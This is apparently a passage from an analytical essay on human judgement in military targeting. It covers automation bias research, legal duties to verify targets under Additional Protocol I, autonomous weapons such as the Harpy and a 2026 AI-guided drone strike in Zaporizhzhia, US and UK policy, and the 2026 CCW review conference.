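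Planners can also test how many aircraft a person can follow. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watch a simulated swarm for seven seconds, during which one drone disappears, and then report the missing drone's colour and rate their own mental workload. The experimenters treat both the colour reports and the workload ratings as depending partly on the size of the previous swarm. A commander who suddenly doubles the number of aircraft may therefore need to allow for the change as well as the new total.

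Some direct evidence supports training people with deliberate machine errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though they could still follow a wrong diagnosis. The sample was small and the task was not military. The West Point results are consistent with this finding, but the cadets' education differed from the civilians' in too many ways to attribute the results to one kind of training.

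Such training becomes more important as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make significantly more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row has had no practice at spotting a wrong one. Trainers can provide that practice in a simulator, with false launchers that look like the lorries in the valley. They should also include correct advice that looks doubtful, or officers may learn to say no by default.

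Organisations have to arrange most of what operators need to be able to decide when asked, because operators cannot choose their own displays, staffing or exercises. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and US Army and Navy air defences, and recommended a combination of training, design and better processes.

Asking the officer earlier has the least direct evidence, though it follows from Cummings and Mitchell's finding that unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting. An early referral could also let the officer form a view before the software gives its own. Forming a view first may not be enough, because participants in both targeting experiments answered before receiving any advice, and Holbrook's participants still gave way to it more often than not. The early message should include the video and the map,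 so that the officer can check the advice against them when it arrives.

### People without machines

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. More trust in the machine would have saved lives in this case. The official American investigation found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members had reported it descending.

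Ordinary human accuracy is also a modest standard. The cadets misidentified nearly a quarter of the aircraft in practice, with clear pictures and no time limit. Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28% of cases before the robot gave any advice. It would be unfair to compare a machine's errors in combat with the decisions of a rested expert with plenty of time.

A person who reviews a machine's decisions improves them only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 950 right. An officer reviews them all and corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes. If the officer also overrules 5% of the correct answers, that adds about 48 new mistakes, for a total of about 58, which is slightly worse than the program alone. If the officer overrules only 2% of the correct answers, the total falls to 29.

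Automation bias reduces the number of mistakes the officer corrects. An officer who corrects only 10 of the 50 makes the overall result worse if they also overrule just over 1% of the correct answers. This count treats all mistakes as equal, but some are worse than others. If overruling the program means that the aircraft holds fire and looks again, 48 unnecessary delays may be acceptable to avoid attacking 40 lorries.

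A useful trial would compare a crew alone, the software alone and a crew using the software, all with the same images, time limits and workload. The Cipher Brief's article argues that people would do worse than software against a mass drone attack, where waiting for someone to approve each interception could lead to more deaths. That is plausible when drones arrive within seconds of each other over an empty field, and an armed force could test it.

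A trial of this kind needs correct answers to score against, and there isn't one for whether the danger to a family in a barn is excessive. Testers could still observe how officers reach that judgement by putting a barn in the corner of the picture and recording how many ask who is inside, and whether those who have already approved the strike change their answer when a child appears at the door.

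## Why some decisions are reserved for people

Even if trials showed that officers judge targets no better than software does, an armed force could still have reasons to reserve some decisions for people. The law of armed conflict seems to place its duties on people, and many believe that killing should follow from a person's deliberation. People may also notice changes that software would miss, such as when the reason for an attack no longer applies or its surroundings have changed. Better software could eventually detect these changes and perhaps resolve the legal concern, but it would leave the moral concern largely unresolved.

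### Who owes the legal duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target. Lawyers widely read "those" as people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine.

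In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that the duty to verify targets concerns the particular object the attacker is about to hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives, or that there are many in the area, does not establish whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. International judges have reasoned in the same way. When the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar stood trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the court looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

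The duty requires effort rather than success, and states differ on how certain an attacker must be. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's requires "reasonable certainty". Under Britain's, an attacker must treat a target as protected only if there is substantial doubt about whether it is lawful. If an aircraft's software gives a reliable 60% probability that a truck is a launcher, an attack on it might meet the Norwegian standard but not the French one.

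Under the British manual, the duty falls on anyone who has some discretion over how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. This test is hard to apply to a weapon that picks its own target, because some of the discretion then lies with the weapon, which can't owe the duty.

### Four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts:

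- Information gathering means finding out what the object is and what is happening around it.
- Reliability assessment means deciding how far to trust that information.
- Legal characterization means deciding whether such an object is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully hit.
- Individuation means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the other findings apply.

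In a planned attack, the steps in verifying a target may be days apart. Analysts compile a folder on the target, colleagues test their sources, and a headquarters with legal advisers approves it. All of them work with a description of the target, and only the last check before firing, which NATO calls positive identification, matches that description to a real object and completes the verification.

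Sari then asks who would do each part when using two Israeli weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The Harpy flies to an area chosen beforehand, circles while it listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives onto a radar whose signal matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with software that recognises types of target from camera images. Normally the crew assigns a target to each bomb, so Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for several types of target.

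| Part | Harpy | More independent SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the signal library; the weapon listens | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares signals | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares images |
| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon can alter its own profiles |
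| Individuation | The weapon, when it settles on one radar | The weapon, which ranks the candidates, picks one and tracks it |

Both weapons select a specific target after launch. The operator has no particular radar or gun to identify when activating them, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification at that point, however carefully they have planned.

The Harpy has an advantage because the radar signal it follows is also what makes the radar a target. The SPICE-250 would have to rely on features that lawful targets usually have, such as a particular outline. The launch rail in the valley is one such feature, but a load of pipes can look like one.

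Proportionality raises the same problem of timing, because nobody can weigh the danger to people near a truck before the truck has been found. Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its pictures to a person, which slows the attack. It could weigh the harm itself, but he reports near-universal agreement that present software is not good enough. Or it could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last option requires the least from the technology, but it would rule out many attacks, especially if the weapon also had to avoid every house and parked car. It also would not have protected the family in the barn, because the aircraft never detected them.

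### Killing and deliberation

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave an influential version of the moral argument in a 2013 report. He held that a person should decide whether to use lethal force and, in doing so, accept responsibility for each life lost. A machine cannot do this because it has no morality and no life to lose. Giving it the decision also removes a moment when a person might hold back.

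The law permits some killings that a decent person might refuse to carry out. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire. He later wrote that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. A weapon programmed to fire on enemy soldiers would have shot at him unless someone had anticipated such a case and written an exception for it.

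The moral argument that people must deliberate before killing is hard to apply in war, where much lawful killing involves no thought about the individual. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and may never learn who was there. If the argument requires deliberation about each person, such artillery fire is wrong too. If deliberation about the attack is enough, a commander who studies an area and then launches a Harpy may have met the requirement.

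Anyone who argues for reserving these decisions for people also has to consider that machines might kill fewer bystanders. Suppose crews kill ten bystanders in every hundred attacks and software would kill six. Reserving the decision for people would then mean four more bystanders dying in every hundred attacks. Some people would accept those deaths, as they accept that courts should not convict by formula even if the formula made fewer mistakes. But the bystanders killed would have had no say in the matter, and their families might not be consoled to learn that a person had deliberated before the attack.

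Human deliberation matters more for some targets than for others. Few people think it is needed before attacking a missile, but many would want it before attacking a soldier who may be trying to surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict others whose effects users can predict. The distinction between people and objects isn't always clear, because a radar station, for example, usually has a crew.

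Reserving a decision for a person meets the moral demand only if that person deliberates before approving it. An officer who approves a strike in five seconds because the software recommended it has hardly deliberated. Anyone who defends reserved decisions on moral grounds should therefore also insist that officers have the time, information and manageable workload they need to deliberate.

### Noticing that something has changed

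Military manuals already assume that somebody will keep checking a target. The British manual tells commanders to review target lists constantly and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved. The Norwegian manual requires an attacker who loses sight of a person to identify them again. A machine could follow the Norwegian rule fairly easily, but the British one is harder because the building looks the same after the headquarters has left.

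People can draw on knowledge that nobody thought to give the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on the way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. He was using general knowledge about how a war was likely to start, and the system had no rule for that.

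One famous success doesn't show how often people notice such things. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had the right identification on their system and rejected it, and the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked the training and information to doubt their system. A person can notice a change only if they are watching, know what the attack is for and can still stop it. Nobody meets those conditions once a Harpy without a data link has left for its search area.

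This reason therefore supports keeping a person in contact with the attack for as long as possible. Where contact is impossible, it supports short flights and orders that expire early. It gives little support for having a person give approval at take-off and then letting the aircraft search on its own for hours.

### The case for letting machines choose targets

In 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied in *Out of the Loop* that such a ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Both taught at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity.

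Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from weapons that are unlawful only when someone uses them in the wrong way or place. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for instance, nobody can direct it at a particular military objective. They accept that this would be true of some possible autonomous weapons, and that existing law already prohibits them. For other weapons, lawfulness depends on use. Sending a Harpy over a city raises serious doubts about the safety of people nearby, while sending the same weapon against warships on the open sea does not. On this view, the law has to control the officer who decides where to send the weapon, and it can do so without a ban.

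They also argued that a ban was premature because no such weapon had got past the design stage. That claim was doubtful even then, since Israel had sold the Harpy abroad in the 1990s, and it is out of date now. But their wider point about prediction still applies to both sides, because nobody in 2013 could know how well the software would eventually distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

Schmitt and Thurnher expected military pressure to push people out of the decision anyway, because of staffing and speed. A single remotely operated aircraft can need scores of people, and they cite a figure of 55 or more for the Predator. Military planners describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. Schmitt and Thurnher thought a force without fully autonomous weapons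 would inevitably fall behind.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because the argument depends on how much time there is to decide. It is hard to reject when a salvo of missiles is incoming, since a person who takes a minute to decide may be killed first. But an extra minute often does little harm when the target is a truck that the crew has watched since morning. Sari argues similarly that the legal duty to do everything feasible requires people's involvement where they can feasibly verify a target themselves and do it better than the machine. The duty no longer requires this where waiting for them would destroy the military advantage of the attack and the machine is good enough.

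Jamming puts persistent pressure on militaries to let aircraft attack without human approval. An aircraft that needs approval can't attack once the enemy cuts its link, and enemies have become good at cutting links. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia built it this way because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. A force that insists on human approval has to protect its links or accept that some of its aircraft will return without attacking.

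The strongest moral argument for delegation is that machines might be more accurate, but it is also the argument with the least evidence behind it. Schmitt and Thurnher warned that a ban on autonomous weapons might give up weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. If software were shown to verify targets better than a crew, the duty to do everything feasible to verify them might even favour using it. So far supporters have mostly offered predictions, and recognising an object is only part of what an attacker has to get right.

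### Whether a judgement before launch covers a later attack

Both sides accept that the law binds the people who use these weapons, that the weapons themselves cannot be held responsible, and that some are already unlawful. They disagree about how long a human judgement lasts. For example, if an officer launches a search weapon at 06:00 and it attacks a truck at 13:00, the question is whether the officer judged that attack at 06:00 or nobody did.

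The ICRC treats an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, so that person must assess the lawfulness of every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. No one could do this for a large area over many hours, so the ICRC wants limits on targets, area, duration and situations of use.

Sari objects that the officer cannot classify a truck that the weapon has not yet found. He therefore sees two consistent positions. The first is that people must make every legal assessment, which would make every weapon that chooses its own targets unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion because they think the law requires discretion that machines cannot exercise. The second, which Sari holds, is that machines may carry out parts of the assessment after launch.

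| Position | When the judgement takes place | Consequence for a weapon that finds its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lieblich and Benvenisti | When someone exercises discretion over the attack | Unlawful |
| ICRC | At activation, by a person, for every possible strike | Lawful only within tight limits, and never against people |
| Sari | Whenever each duty arises, including after launch | Lawful if people and machine together meet the legal standard |

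Sari's objection is weaker when an officer can know something about every object in an area without having found any of them. If the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, the officer can verify before launch that whatever the weapon hits there will be a military objective. The ICRC's limits are meant to confine these weapons to such areas, but these areas are rare on land, and even at sea a rescue ship may arrive.

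A judgement about surroundings also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose nobody is near a likely target at launch, and each hour there is a 5% chance that someone moves close enough to be hurt and stays there. The chance that the area is still clear after *t* hours is 0.95 to the power *t*, which is 99% after ten minutes, 95% after one hour and 66% after eight. An officer could reasonably rely on the original judgement for ten minutes, but relying on it for eight hours would be much harder to defend unless the weapon could detect new arrivals.

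Sari allows people to delegate all four parts of verification, provided that the machine is capable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The weak point in his position is that nobody has shown that a machine meets this standard in a valley with farm lorries and occupied barns. Until someone does, his approach leads to much the same practice there as the ICRC's. Either a person looks at the truck before the strike, or the weapon withdraws when it detects anything doubtful. The two approaches would differ over a future machine that had been shown to meet the standard.

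### Target-selecting drones in combat

A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said the drone could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that it had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone in that mode.

A Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. Three days earlier, Savić (2026), in *Guided Bomb Attack on Zaporizhzhia Enterprise, 2 Dead, 17 Injured*, had reported that Russia was deploying AI-enabled attack drones in the region. The drone dived towards a filling station, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published the findings on 24 August, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*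 summarises them in detail.

Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that nobody was steering the drone at the end. In their account, people and software took different decisions:

| Decision | Who took it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To make propane tanks a type of target | The people who trained the system | Code in a recovered computer module |
| To send the drone to this filling station | Human operators | The investigators' conclusion |
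| To choose the exact object to hit | Software, which probably chose the propane tanks | Inference from the code, the computer and the missing antennas |

The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона* reports that the drone failed to fly around the building on the way to its presumed target, so nobody appears to have chosen the building as a target.

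The physical evidence is fairly good. Times journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the device was its product. The module was unencrypted, so the Ukrainians could read which objects the system had learned to recognise and attack. Katola (2026) also reported the lack of encryption in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

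The clues are stronger together than alone. A drone without control antennas might follow a fixed route, and it might use the terrain photographs on the module only to navigate, as the V2U does. The code is the best evidence of target selection, but the two intact drones came from other attacks, and the investigators belong to one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

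In Zaporizhzhia, people picked the filling station, but the software seems to have chosen the object as well as steered the drone over the last stretch. More commonly, the operator also picks the object and software only does the steering. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* relays Bondar's caution that this technology does not make every stage of an operation autonomous. Some headlines went further than the findings, including Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which called the drone "fully autonomous".

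The strike is a difficult case for anyone who expects human decisions to protect civilians. A filling station is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military objective, and people made the worst choices, which were to attack propane tanks and to send the drone to this station. In Sari's terms, the legal characterization had probably gone wrong before the drone took off, and perfect recognition would only have led it to the tanks more reliably. An operator with a live picture might have seen people nearby and turned the drone away, but might also have continued if already willing to attack a filling station.

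### American and British policy

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government said that the appropriate level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. An officer who understands a search weapon, studies its area and decides to launch it may therefore have exercised enough judgement. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

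American policy seems to be moving towards less direct human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it predicts systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

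The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be current practice, but the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, which the president has ordered the department to update, doesn't require it. The statement also doesn't specify which decisions are critical. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Given its rank and purpose, the command will presumably press for wider permission to use what it builds.

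Britain's published policy is worded differently but is similarly open to interpretation. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence declared it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Choosing each target would clearly count as such involvement, and setting the target types, area and time limit might also count, depending on the context. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, partly to make clear what its policy covered, but the government declined.

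Britain is debating whether people must still select targets. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, published by 72news.ru, mentions in one line that the Financial Times learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. A second-hand mention on a Russian regional news site is thin evidence and does not show that ministers have changed the policy. If they do change it, the important detail will be whether software may choose only among targets that people have already verified, or may also find and verify new ones.

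### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By June 2026, their group of experts had a draft text, which Sari examines. The draft covers weapons that can find, choose and attack targets on their own once an operator has switched them on. It excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

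Some delegations worry that this exclusion could become a loophole, putting a weapon outside the rules even if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. The draft also calls for human judgement and control, though not constant direct control, and for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this last phrase could mean that a person must make each legal assessment, as the ICRC believes, or only that a person must answer for it. The draft therefore leaves the dispute over judgements made before launch unresolved.

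The treaty's parties began their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though its forces have as much reason as any to want drones that keep working when jammed.

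The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. The final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November. The parties then gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

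Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument the month before.

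The existing law of armed conflict still applies to these weapons in the meantime. When the experts report in 2028, any party will again be able to block their recommendation.
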